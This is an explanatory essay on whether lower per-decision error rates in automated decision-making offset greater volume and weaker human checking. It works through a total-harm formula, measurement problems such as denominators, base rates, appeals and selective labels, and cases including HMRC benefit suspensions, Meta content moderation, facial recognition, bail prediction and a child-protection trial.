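# Do lower error rates per decision offset greater volume in automated decisions?

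## Total harm as volume, error rate, checking and harm per error

Automated decision-making means letting software decide individual cases that a person would otherwise decide, or that nobody would have looked at. Welfare and tax offices use it to claim debts, online platforms to remove posts, lenders to approve loans and trading firms to send orders to an exchange. A common argument for it is that people tire, forget and treat similar cases differently, so replacing them with software that is wrong less often should reduce the harm from wrong decisions.

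A lower error rate does not by itself mean less total harm. An office that is wrong half as often but decides ten times as many cases makes five times as many mistakes. The harm then depends on how many of those mistakes someone catches in time and how badly each of the rest harms the person affected. The factor that mattered most was different in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, automated takedowns of online content and several trading accidents. In other cases, automation did reduce harm.

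The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the case for automated decisions the "Awful Human Argument" and think it far too optimistic for decisions about people. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, defend a more careful version, in which a public office should ask whether human or digital procedures will work better, and digital ones need not be perfect to be the better choice. That test is sensible, but it doesn't specify how to measure "better". An office could measure errors per decision or total harm, and one can fall while the other rises.

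A *decision* is one determination about one case, by a person or a machine, and *volume* is the number of decisions in a period. The *error rate* is the share of decisions that are wrong by a stated standard. It means little unless the report also states which decisions are in the denominator. For example, an office that looks at 100,000 people and accuses 2,000, 1,000 of them wrongly, has wrongly accused 1% of the people it looked at and half of the people it accused. A *wrongful action* is an action against a case that should have been left alone, and a *missed case* is one that was left alone but called for action. *Inspection* is any check that can catch an error before or after the decision takes effect, including an appeal. The *catch rate* is the share of errors that inspection finds and corrects before they do their main damage, and *harm per error* is the average damage from an error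 that inspection does not catch in time.

### The formula and a worked example

Total harm is then a product of four factors:

H = N × e × (1 − d) × s

Here N is volume, e the error rate, d the catch rate and s the harm per error. Two recent papers use nearly the same expression. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a study of how institutions such as patent offices cope with AI-written submissions, Naito (2026) multiplies volume by the error probability and the share of errors that reviewers miss to get the number of undetected errors per period. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate the expected loss on one decision by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets through and causes harm, and the severity of that harm. Multiplying that loss by the number of decisions gives H.

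Their worked example, which uses stylised numbers, shows how much the catch rate alone can change the expected loss when the model's accuracy stays the same. A lender handles 1,000 applications a month, 3% of its decisions involve a technical failure, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures get through and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% get through and the expected loss falls to $225,000.

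Total harm is, by definition, the number of decisions times the share that are wrong, times the share of those errors that nobody corrects, times the average harm from each uncorrected error. The dispute is therefore about how these four factors change when an office automates. Changing one factor in the calculation and assuming that the other three stay the same is risky. To do this, Srivastava and Sah need to assume explicitly that the failure rate does not depend on how automated the deployment is, and they explain how that assumption might fail. Heavily automated systems may get more testing, which would lower the rate, or they may encounter more unusual cases because they handle more decisions, which would raise it.

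To compare the world before automation (subscript 0) with the world after it (subscript 1), divide one total by the other:

H₁/H₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (e₁/e₀) × ((1 − d₁)/(1 − d₀)) × (s₁/s₀)

Harm falls only if this product is below 1. In an invented example, an office makes 20,000 decisions a year by hand, gets 10% wrong and catches half of the errors. It then installs a system that makes 500,000 decisions a year and gets 2% wrong, but the office now catches only a fifth of the errors.

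| | By hand | Automated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20,000 | 500,000 | 25 |
| Error rate (of all decisions) | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Share of errors not caught | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Harm per error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total harm (uncaught errors) | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |

The machine's error rate is a fifth of the old one, but the total harm is eight times as large. Most of the increase comes from volume, since 5,000 errors would have gone uncaught even if inspection had still caught half of them. At the new volume, bringing total harm back to the level of the original 1,000 uncaught errors would require an error rate of 0.25%, a catch rate of 90%, or an eighth of the former harm per error. The office could also keep the new system unchanged and stop at 62,500 decisions.

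The third ratio uses the share of errors that inspection misses, so the same drop in the catch rate raises harm by a larger proportion where inspection was already good. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles harm, while a drop from 50% to 49% raises it by only 2%.

Wrongful actions and missed cases usually do different amounts of damage, so where the data allow, one should calculate the product separately for each and add the results. H is a total, or an average if spread over many years, and does not measure how losses cluster. Correlated errors, which share a cause such as one faulty rule, can cause a decade's worth of average losses in a single morning, as the trading incidents will show.

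### The four premises of the offset claim

The *offset claim* is the claim that a lower error rate outweighs greater volume and lighter inspection, so that total harm falls. Set out in full, it rests on four premises:

1. The machine errs less often than the people it replaces.
2. Volume grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls.
3. Inspection still catches at least the same share of errors.
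4. An error that slips through does no more damage than before.

If all four premises hold, the product of the ratios is below 1. They are sufficient but not necessary, because a wide margin on one can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, if a machine has a tenth of the error rate, the product can stay below 1 even when volume triples and inspection is somewhat weaker. In the invented example, premises 1 and 4 hold and the other two fail.

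The Awful Human Argument, as Solove and Matsumi state it, consists only of the first premise. The evidence for that premise can be good. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), Coglianese and Lai list fatigue, memory failures, implicit bias and groupthink among the reasons human decisions go wrong, and think machines may well do better on an important set of tasks. They also want agencies to validate a digital system against the existing process before relying on it. That advice is worth taking seriously because in some of the historical cases the machine was not more accurate.

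In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that hiring, credit and admissions decisions rarely rest with one person. Bureaucracies make them, with formal rules, several people in defined roles and chances to challenge the result. Software that takes over such a process may also remove an applicant's chance to tell a loan officer that the credit file is wrong. If this is right, the fair comparison is between the errors that get past the whole office and those that get past the whole automated process. In the invented example, these are 5% and 1.6% of decisions, so a fivefold advantage in raw accuracy shrinks to about threefold before volume is taken into account.

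Total errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if volume grows enough. Naito imagines a review agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, because of extra volume that the applicants chose and the agency did not. A similar surge may already be under way. Naito reports that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, and that the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. At that volume, an examiner's error rate would have to fall to about 37% of its old level to keep the number of errors constant. Naito argues that where single failures are grave, their absolute number determines what a society can tolerate, so weak oversight is not justified merely because AI errs less than people.

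*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt the third premise. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result is bound by human time. If the model is right, the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check keeps widening, and keeping the catch rate constant becomes steadily more expensive relative to making the decisions.

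On harm per error, the fourth factor, Solove and Matsumi argue that consistency, usually considered an advantage of algorithms, makes bias worse. Human bias is erratic and each biased person decides relatively few cases, whereas an algorithm applies the same bias every time. They cite Stijn Broecke of the OECD, who warns that AI in hiring could do far more damage than biased recruiters through the "volume and velocity" of its decisions. Volume is already a separate factor in the formula, so it should not be counted again under harm per error. Consistency can still raise harm per error, because the same people may lose each time and a tenth wrongful refusal probably hurts more than a first.

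### Substitution, expansion and net harm

Automation can *substitute* for decisions that people were already making, or *expand* the number of decisions by adding ones that nobody made before. Most real systems do both, but the strength of the claim that lower error rates offset greater volume differs greatly between the two.

Under pure substitution, the volume ratio is 1 and the second premise holds whenever the first does. Suppose that the 500,000 automated decisions in the example include the 20,000 that the office used to make by hand, and that the automated error and catch rates are the same for all of them. Uncaught errors among those 20,000 cases drop from 1,000 to 320. The other 480,000 decisions produce 7,680 uncaught errors, all in cases that nobody had decided before. Someone who studies only the first group will correctly report that automation cut harm by about two thirds, and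 someone who counts complaints across both groups will correctly report a large increase, since total uncaught errors rise from 1,000 to 8,000.

The 480,000 extra cases existed before the system did, though, and the office was missing any that called for action. The figure of 1,000 for the old system leaves out these missed cases because it covers only the cases that somebody decided, so it would be wrong to compare those 7,680 errors with zero. H is therefore *gross* harm, the damage from errors in the decisions made. *Net* harm subtracts the benefits of the extra decisions, including the missed cases that they prevent.

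Suppose that 24,000 of the extra cases called for action, and that the 7,680 uncaught errors consist of 4,800 missed cases and 2,880 wrongful actions. The people in the missed cases are no worse off than they were when nobody looked at their cases. The system acts rightly in the other 19,200 cases that called for action, but it also takes the 2,880 wrongful actions. The expansion does more good than harm if a wrongful action does less than about 6.7 times the damage that a right action prevents. A reminder letter easily meets that condition, but a demand that somebody repay years of income may well not.

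Extra capacity can also reduce the harm caused by delay. Coglianese and Lai cite the US Internal Revenue Service, which in early 2022 estimated that it had a backlog of up to 35 million tax returns from the year before and planned to hire as many as 10,000 people to clear it. A system that cleared such a backlog with a modest error rate might do far more good than its gross harm suggests.

Net harm can mislead because one person's benefit does not repair another person's loss. Barocas and colleagues make a related complaint about cost-benefit arguments for decisions based on limited information. They say these arguments tend to ignore which groups are made worse off, and that an organisation weighing costs and benefits from its own point of view may reach a different answer from the people it decides about. It is therefore better to report gross and net harm side by side than to report net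 harm alone.

### A model of reward, penalty and supervision

Juan Mateos-Garcia, then at the innovation foundation Nesta, analysed the trade-off between more good decisions and more errors in *To err is algorithm* (2017), a Robohub essay with a small economic model in its appendix. His example is an online video company whose algorithm matches adverts to videos with accuracy a, the probability that a decision is correct. A correct decision earns a reward r and a wrong one incurs a penalty p, so without supervision the expected value of a decision is ar − (1 − a)p. This is positive when the odds of being right, a/(1 − a), exceed p/r. For the expected value to be positive, the algorithm has to be right more than 50% of the time if the penalty equals the reward, and more than 99% of the time if the penalty is 99 times the reward.

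Human supervisors then check a share k of the decisions, and the model assumes that they correct every error they see. Over n decisions the expected value, before wages, is

E(n) = nar + n(1 − a)kr − n(1 − a)(1 − k)p

The first term is the reward from decisions that were right to begin with. The second is the reward from wrong decisions that a supervisor put right, and the third is the penalty from errors that nobody checked. That last term is the total harm formula in other letters, with n for volume, 1 − a for the error rate, k for the catch rate and p for harm per error. (Two of the essay's other equations contain algebraic slips; this one is sound, and the rest follows from it.) Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

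E(n) = n × [r − (1 − a)(1 − k)(r + p)]

Every decision earns r unless it is an uncaught error, which forfeits the reward and incurs the penalty as well.

With the invented office's numbers in this expression, automation can increase gross harm while improving the net result. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 30, manual processing leaves 5% of decisions as uncaught errors, so each decision is worth 1 − 0.05 × 31 = −0.55 on average and the year ends at −11,000. Automation lowers the share of uncaught errors to 1.6%, so each decision is worth about 0.5 and the year ends at +252,000, even though total penalties rise from 30,000 to 240,000. At a penalty of 100, the office loses 81,000 by hand and 308,000 with the machine, although the average automated decision is still much better than the average manual one. The two net results are equal when the penalty is about 68 times the reward. These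 sums leave out running costs, but they show that a lower error rate can't settle either the gross or the net question without an estimate of the harm per error.

The model also shows why premises 1 and 3 are in tension. Checking a share k of decisions raises the average value of a decision by (1 − a)k(r + p), and is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the cost of checking. The gain falls in proportion to the error rate. A supervisor who picks cases at random finds about one error in every ten cases when 10% of decisions are wrong, but one in every fifty when 2% are. An organisation that watches its costs will therefore check less as its algorithm improves, unless the penalty is very high. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes the same problem for managers, some of whom may end up preferring a less reliable system because it keeps their staff alert.

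Mateos-Garcia describes a race between the data scientists who build the algorithm and the supervisors who check it, and expects the data scientists to win. One algorithm, or one improvement to it, applies to millions of decisions at once, while supervisors have to check decisions one at a time. To hold k constant, checks must grow in proportion to volume, and supervision comes to take up most of the wage bill. If the office in the example caught half of its errors by checking half of its decisions, it made 10,000 checks a year. Doing the same for 500,000 decisions takes 250,000 checks, and even the reduced catch rate of a fifth takes 100,000. If the same staff still make only 10,000 checks, they cover 2% of decisions and 9,800 errors get through. Checking the riskiest cases would catch more errors than checking at random, but is unlikely to catch the 25 times as many needed to restore the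 original catch rate.

Mateos-Garcia also expects accuracy to fall as volume grows, because an algorithm that makes more decisions encounters more unusual cases and gives people more reason to game it. This is a conjecture, and learning from more data works in the other direction. If accuracy does fall, the average error rate understates how many errors each added decision brings. Suppose the system expands from 500,000 to 510,000 decisions and its error rate rises from 2% to 2.1%. Errors rise from 10,000 to 10,710, so the 10,000 extra decisions bring 710 extra errors. That is a marginal rate of 7.1%, more than three times the average that the organisation would publish. *To Err is Algorithm* (Mateos-Garcia, 2017), a formal paper with the same title as the essay, concludes that falling accuracy, gaming and the rising cost of supervision may together limit how many decisions are worth automating.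 The essay gives YouTube as an example of a company that reached such a limit. It stopped placing adverts on videos with fewer than ten thousand views, where a good match earned little and a bad one could be costly.

The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. One is that supervisors never make mistakes, so k is both the share of decisions checked and the share of errors caught. If supervisors notice only half of the errors in the decisions they check, the catch rate is half of k. Another is that decisions are independent, which rules out correlated errors. A third is that reward and penalty stay fixed as volume grows, although a company's mistakes may attract more attention as it becomes prominent, or less as users get used to them.

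This model differs from total harm mainly because p counts only the penalty that falls on the organisation making the decisions. YouTube stopped because the penalty fell on YouTube. Mateos-Garcia notes that some penalties arrive late, are hard to measure or fall outside the organisation, and an organisation that is not affected by them will keep adding decisions well past the point where the harm to everyone exceeds the benefit. Catalini and colleagues similarly find that releasing autonomous AI agents unverified becomes rational for each firm while the risk falls on others. A welfare office that sends a false debt notice may face no penalty, and may even record the repayment as income.

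## How an error rate per decision is measured

Two people who call a system "more accurate" may be dividing by different groups of decisions, counting different mistakes or judging by different standards. Any of these choices can change the ratio e₁/e₀ in the total harm formula, even if the decisions get no better or worse.

### Denominators and kinds of error

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports its mistaken removals both as a share of everything people post and as a share of everything it removes. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items posted, and about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Both figures count the same mistakes, but the second is more than 100 times the first because Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted. By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on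 Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

The error rate for facial recognition depends heavily on whether false alerts are divided by faces scanned or by alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for cameras that compare passers-by in London with a watchlist, or ten false alerts out of more than three million faces scanned. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, counts 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, so about 0.5% of alerts were wrong. Both rates are low, but the second is more than 1,400 times the first.

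Either denominator works in the total harm formula as long as N counts the same decisions. Multiplying the one-in-1,000 rate by the number of removals would understate Meta's wrongful removals by a factor of more than 100. Pooling different kinds of decisions can also mislead. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so an overall rate mostly describes spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore estimates wrongful removals separately for each type of harm and adds up the estimates.

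None of these figures covers missed cases. The usual measures are *precision*, the share of actions that were right, and *recall*, the share of cases needing action in which the system acted. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were right. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the EU's law on online platforms should be read as requiring precision and recall.

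The EU's reporting templates now require accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that platforms reported for the second half of 2025. For user content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy, 86% precision and 0.15% recall. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall.

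### What happens when the cases are less suspicious

Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of screened cases that really call for action. If p is the base rate, t the share of guilty cases that a detector flags and f the share of innocent cases that it flags, then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector catches 99% of guilty people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. An office uses it to screen 100,000 people, 10% of whom are guilty, and then another 100,000, 0.5% of whom are guilty.

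| | 10% guilty | 0.5% guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people | 10,000 | 500 |
| Guilty people flagged | 9,900 | 495 |
| Innocent people flagged | 900 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 33% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 1% | 1% |

The detector performs equally well in both groups, with an error rate of 1% over everyone screened in each. But the share of accusations that are wrong rises from 8% in the first group to 67% in the second. For 92% of accusations to be correct in the second group, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.045% of innocent people, about 1/22 of its current rate.

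An office with few staff tends to look at the most suspicious cases first, and a cheap automated check lets it work much further down the list. Precision will then fall unless the detector improves, so a precision figure from the original caseload does not reliably predict precision on the larger one.

Two facial recognition trials in London each wrongly flagged a tiny share of passers-by, but the share of alerts that were wrong differed widely. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras with one false alert, and the operation led to 37 arrests for breaches of court-imposed conditions alone, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. At most about one alert in 38 was therefore wrong. At railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, and the only alert was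 false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September the rail trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. One false alert in each trial is too few for a close comparison, and the watchlists may have differed.

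In 2024 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ran a pilot that matched Child Benefit claimants against airline passenger data to find people who had moved abroad. It suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, and 61% of them proved ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. In the first rollout, from August 2025, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and by April 2026 had confirmed only 38% as ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). For the rollout, HMRC had widened the search from 12 months of travel to five years. It had also dropped an initial check of payroll records, which in the pilot had kept it from suspending payments to 527 people with UK jobs.

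The number of eligible people whose payments HMRC suspended rose about tenfold, from 1,411 to about 14,156. The later figure includes 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored after a late payroll check. The increase came from 6.5 times as many suspensions and an error rate per suspension about 1.5 times as high.

### The standard of truth

The size of the fall in HMRC's success rate depends on the denominator. The National Audit Office prefers to divide by all the data matches that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check removed, which gives 54% for the pilot and 38% for the rollout. HMRC attributes the remaining gap to a change in the standard of proof. When complaints mounted, it let claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The auditors think this probably made eligibility easier to establish. If so, part of the apparent rise in errors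 comes from a change in what HMRC counted as an error, but the published figures don't show how much.

Whether a suspension counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Some residents of Northern Ireland flew out from there and came home through Ireland and across the land border, so the flight data showed a departure but no return. Flagging them was correct under HMRC's matching rule, given the travel data, but stopping their payments was legally wrong because UK residents who are responsible for a child are broadly entitled to those payments. For those with a UK job, the suspension was also questionable on the information HMRC held, because its payroll records suggested that they still lived in the UK.

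An agency that measures its software against its own rule will find only failures to apply that rule. If the rule is unlawful, software that applies it perfectly has an error rate of zero by the agency's standard, though its error rate under the law may be very high. A fair comparison between people and machines requires one standard for both and a definition of what counts as a decision. HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. All of those 14,156 people received a wrong decision if the suspension counts as the decision, but most did not if only the final ruling on eligibility counts. The disputed 20% figure for Robodebt raises a similar question.

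### Audits, appeals and outcomes

An expert audit of a random sample is usually the best starting point. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples items it has acted on, and reviewers label whether each one violates its policies. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements, and Meta reports the result as a 95% range. Sampling error is easy to control, since a random sample of 1,000 removals would measure a 9% error rate to within about two percentage points.

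Sampling error is seldom the main worry, though. The labels depend on how the company trains its reviewers, so a change in training can look like a change in the content itself. When Meta's estimates of adult nudity on Facebook and Instagram rose in the third quarter of 2025, it attributed most of the increase to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would also use AI tools to measure how common violating content is. If those tools misread the same posts that the removal systems misread, the measurement will miss those errors.

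Auditing removals cannot reveal missed cases either. To find those, an auditor has to sample the posts the system left alone, and if one in 1,000 of them breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten violations. Wei and colleagues propose grouping posts by a classifier's suspicion score and sampling within each group, and their simulations suggest that recall can then be estimated by reviewing far fewer posts.

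Appeals are easier to count because the organisation already records them. But people appeal only if they know about the decision, care enough to contest it and are able to. A low appeal rate may therefore mean that there were few errors or that the appeal form discouraged people. The low dispute rates for Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Reversals can also overstate errors if reviewers overturn decisions out of goodwill or apply a more generous standard than the original one.

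The third method is to wait for the outcome and see whether the borrower defaulted or the patient had the disease. Its great advantage is that the answer doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a rulebook, but the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals are a poor estimate of an error rate, but they can show that the rate is at least a certain size. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, set out the argument for content removals. Let D be the number of removals, F the unknown number that were wrongful and R the number that the platform reversed on appeal. Suppose that each reversal belongs to a different removal among the D, and that the second reviewer used the same evidence and the same standard and was right. Then the reversed removals are a subset of the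 wrongful ones, so

R ≤ F

R can't exceed F, no matter who appealed. If only the best-informed tenth of users appeal, R will be far below F. If a share ε of the reversals overturned correct decisions, because the reviewer erred or was lenient, the bound becomes F ≥ (1 − ε)R.

In the paper's illustration, a platform removes one million items after promising that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It then reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%, which is enough to show that it missed its target without auditing a sample. The platform could have met the target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were not genuine corrections. Because the count of reversals can only rise, the breach is visible once the count passes 30,000, about 64% of the final total.

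The same reasoning sets an upper limit on recall. The platform may also have left up 140,000 items that it later removed after users reported them. If so, even if all one million original removals were correct, it acted on at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating items, or 87.7%. This limit holds only if the million includes every removal of violating content in that area, by any route.

The paper contains no data, and it states explicitly that the test works in one direction only. Few reversals may mean few errors, few appeals, or a platform that refuses most appeals. A platform that grants fewer appeals reduces reversals without correcting any errors. A second reviewer who shares the system's rulebook and training also shares its blind spots. If both misread a policy in the same way, wrongful removals survive appeal, and an audit by colleagues with the same training also overstates precision.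 Some evidence suggests that internal review leaves errors uncorrected. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed about 30% of roughly 165 million contested decisions over two years, while outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People chose which cases to take to those bodies, so the 52% can't be applied to decisions in general.

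The test also needs a target that doesn't depend on appeals. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, its appeal record can't contradict its accuracy figure, because the two are the same measurement. Agarwal and colleagues point out that EU law permits this definition and doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance.

Outside content moderation, the condition about evidence will often not be met, because people who contest a benefit decision usually send in new documents. The paper treats a decision on new evidence as a new decision and excludes it. That makes sense if the original decision is judged by the information the agency held. But if it is judged by the law, a correct reversal on new evidence still shows that the original decision was wrong, so the bound still holds.

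The share of all decisions reversed on appeal is a minimum for the error rate. It can refute a claim that a machine's error rate is very low, but it can't establish that the machine makes fewer errors per decision than the people it replaced. Suppose an office used to reverse 5% of its clerks' decisions on appeal and now reverses 2% of the software's. The true error rates could be 6% for the clerks and 10% for the software if people find the software's decisions harder to challenge.

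### Selective labels

A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) analyses this situation, in which the true outcome, or label, exists for only some of the cases and the decision-maker under evaluation selected which ones.

Missing outcomes distort the comparison most when the judge knows something that the data do not contain. In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 whose families have come to court to vouch for them, and six of these, or 10%, fail to appear. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 20 would have failed to appear if released. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants estimates the risk for everyone with this file at 10%. It recommends releasing all 100, apparently freeing 40 more people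 at no extra risk per release. In fact, 26 of the 100 would fail to appear. The judge looks needlessly harsh because the data contain no outcomes for the 40 jailed defendants.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such outcomes estimates how likely an outcome is among people whom a human had already selected. Its users then apply the estimate as if it held for everyone.

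Medical researchers have called a version of this problem *verification bias* since the 1980s. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so a study limited to tested patients can give a wrong estimate of how well a cheaper test works on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites evidence that limiting evaluation to tested patients can also substantially bias performance estimates for clinical machine learning.

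Some errors stay hidden because only some cases produce an outcome that can be checked. Courts see what released defendants do but not what detained defendants would have done, so they can't see which detentions were needless. HMRC learns about the claimants it investigates, but not about ineligible claimants whom the travel data never matched. The London police can count false alerts but not the wanted people who passed the cameras unrecognised.

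Statistical methods can help with the missing outcomes, but they require further assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a defendant jailed by a strict judge might have been released by a lenient one, so the lenient judge's cases supply some of the missing outcomes. The 2018 paper instead relies on human judgment where experts consistently agree, which helps only if the experts are right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values when judges may have had information the algorithm lacked. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of being decided either way.

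A more direct remedy is to choose a small share of cases at random and find out the truth about them, whatever the prediction was. A tax office can do this by auditing some ordinary returns. A court would have to release some defendants whom the judge considers dangerous.

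## Automation that replaces human decisions one for one

The claim that lower error rates offset greater volume is easiest to defend when software takes over a fixed number of decisions and someone measures what happens to the people affected. Researchers have compared software with human decision-making in clinics, bail courts, child protection, breast screening and city traffic. The results mostly favour the software, though in two of the best studies people still made the final decision.

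### Statistical rules against expert judgement

In the 1950s, clinicians predicted whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend by reading the file, perhaps holding an interview, and forming a judgement. The alternative was a formula that gave each fact a fixed weight. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two methods across about twenty studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinicians or better.

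*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Its advantage held regardless of the experts' experience, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

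This is solid evidence that a machine can err less often than the people it replaces, but the margin is modest. If an expert is right in 60% of cases and a formula in 70%, errors fall by a quarter. An office that used the formula to decide a third more cases would make as many errors as before. The comparisons also measured only how accurate the predictions were, not how offices used them or how much harm the wrong ones did.

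### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, came closer to a real decision by studying short hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether an arrested person goes home or to jail until trial. They used roughly 750,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, and to test it on cases it had not seen. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

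In simulation, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did would have cut crime (here mainly meaning failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The number of hearings is the same in both versions.

Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers also compared the algorithm with stricter judges who saw similar defendants. The algorithm chose whom to jail from among the people lenient judges had released, until it was as strict as the stricter judges. It prevented more crime per additional person jailed than those judges did. The headline percentages also depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records.

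Later disputes have been more about how judges use predictions than about the predictions themselves. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Judges released slightly more people at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and missed court dates did not fall. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, cite work by Albright (2023) showing that judges were less lenient toward Black defendants when they overrode risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

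A judge may also care about things the simulation did not score, such as a defendant's addiction or whether the defendant would lose a job if jailed. Some of the judges' apparent errors would then reflect different goals. The bail study shows that a large gain was possible with the same number of decisions, but it does not show that any court has achieved it.

### A randomised trial in child protection

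Grimon and Mills tested a tool in practice in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to review reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams decide whether to send an investigator for each report, and they send one in about 30% of cases. Most of the other families are not contacted and often never learn that anyone reported them. The number of decisions depends on how many reports come in, which the office cannot control.

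The tool predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. It relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not use the current allegation. Given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, it ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score.

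The researchers randomised whether the team could see a household's score. Each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the trial compared families whose scores were always available to the team with families whose scores never were. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the discussions where they had it.

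Grimon and Mills measured harm to the children using statewide hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the tool had influenced. Among 3,431 children reported in the first year, the average number of later hospital visits for injuries fell from 0.21 to 0.15 per child, or 29%. The 95% confidence interval implied by their standard error runs from about 6% to 51%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The share of children in the worst 1% on a combined index of hospital harm fell from 1.6% to about 0.5%. Grimon and Mills chose the first-year sample after registering their plan, but the main results also hold in the full sample.

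The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, while the investigation rate stayed the same both overall and for children with high scores. The children they left alone came to less harm afterwards than those left alone without the tool, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams therefore missed fewer cases at the same volume of decisions and investigations.

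The risk score helped even though it did not make workers follow it. The researchers attribute this to the score summarising the family's history, which left the team free to concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Notes from the meetings support this. When the score was available, workers paid more attention to new details in the allegation, to every child in the household and to which adult had custody. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but state law would still require an investigation.

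Teams probably also conducted fewer unnecessary investigations with the tool. Without it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with the tool, the rates were comparable. The sample contained only 170 Black children, so this estimate is rough.

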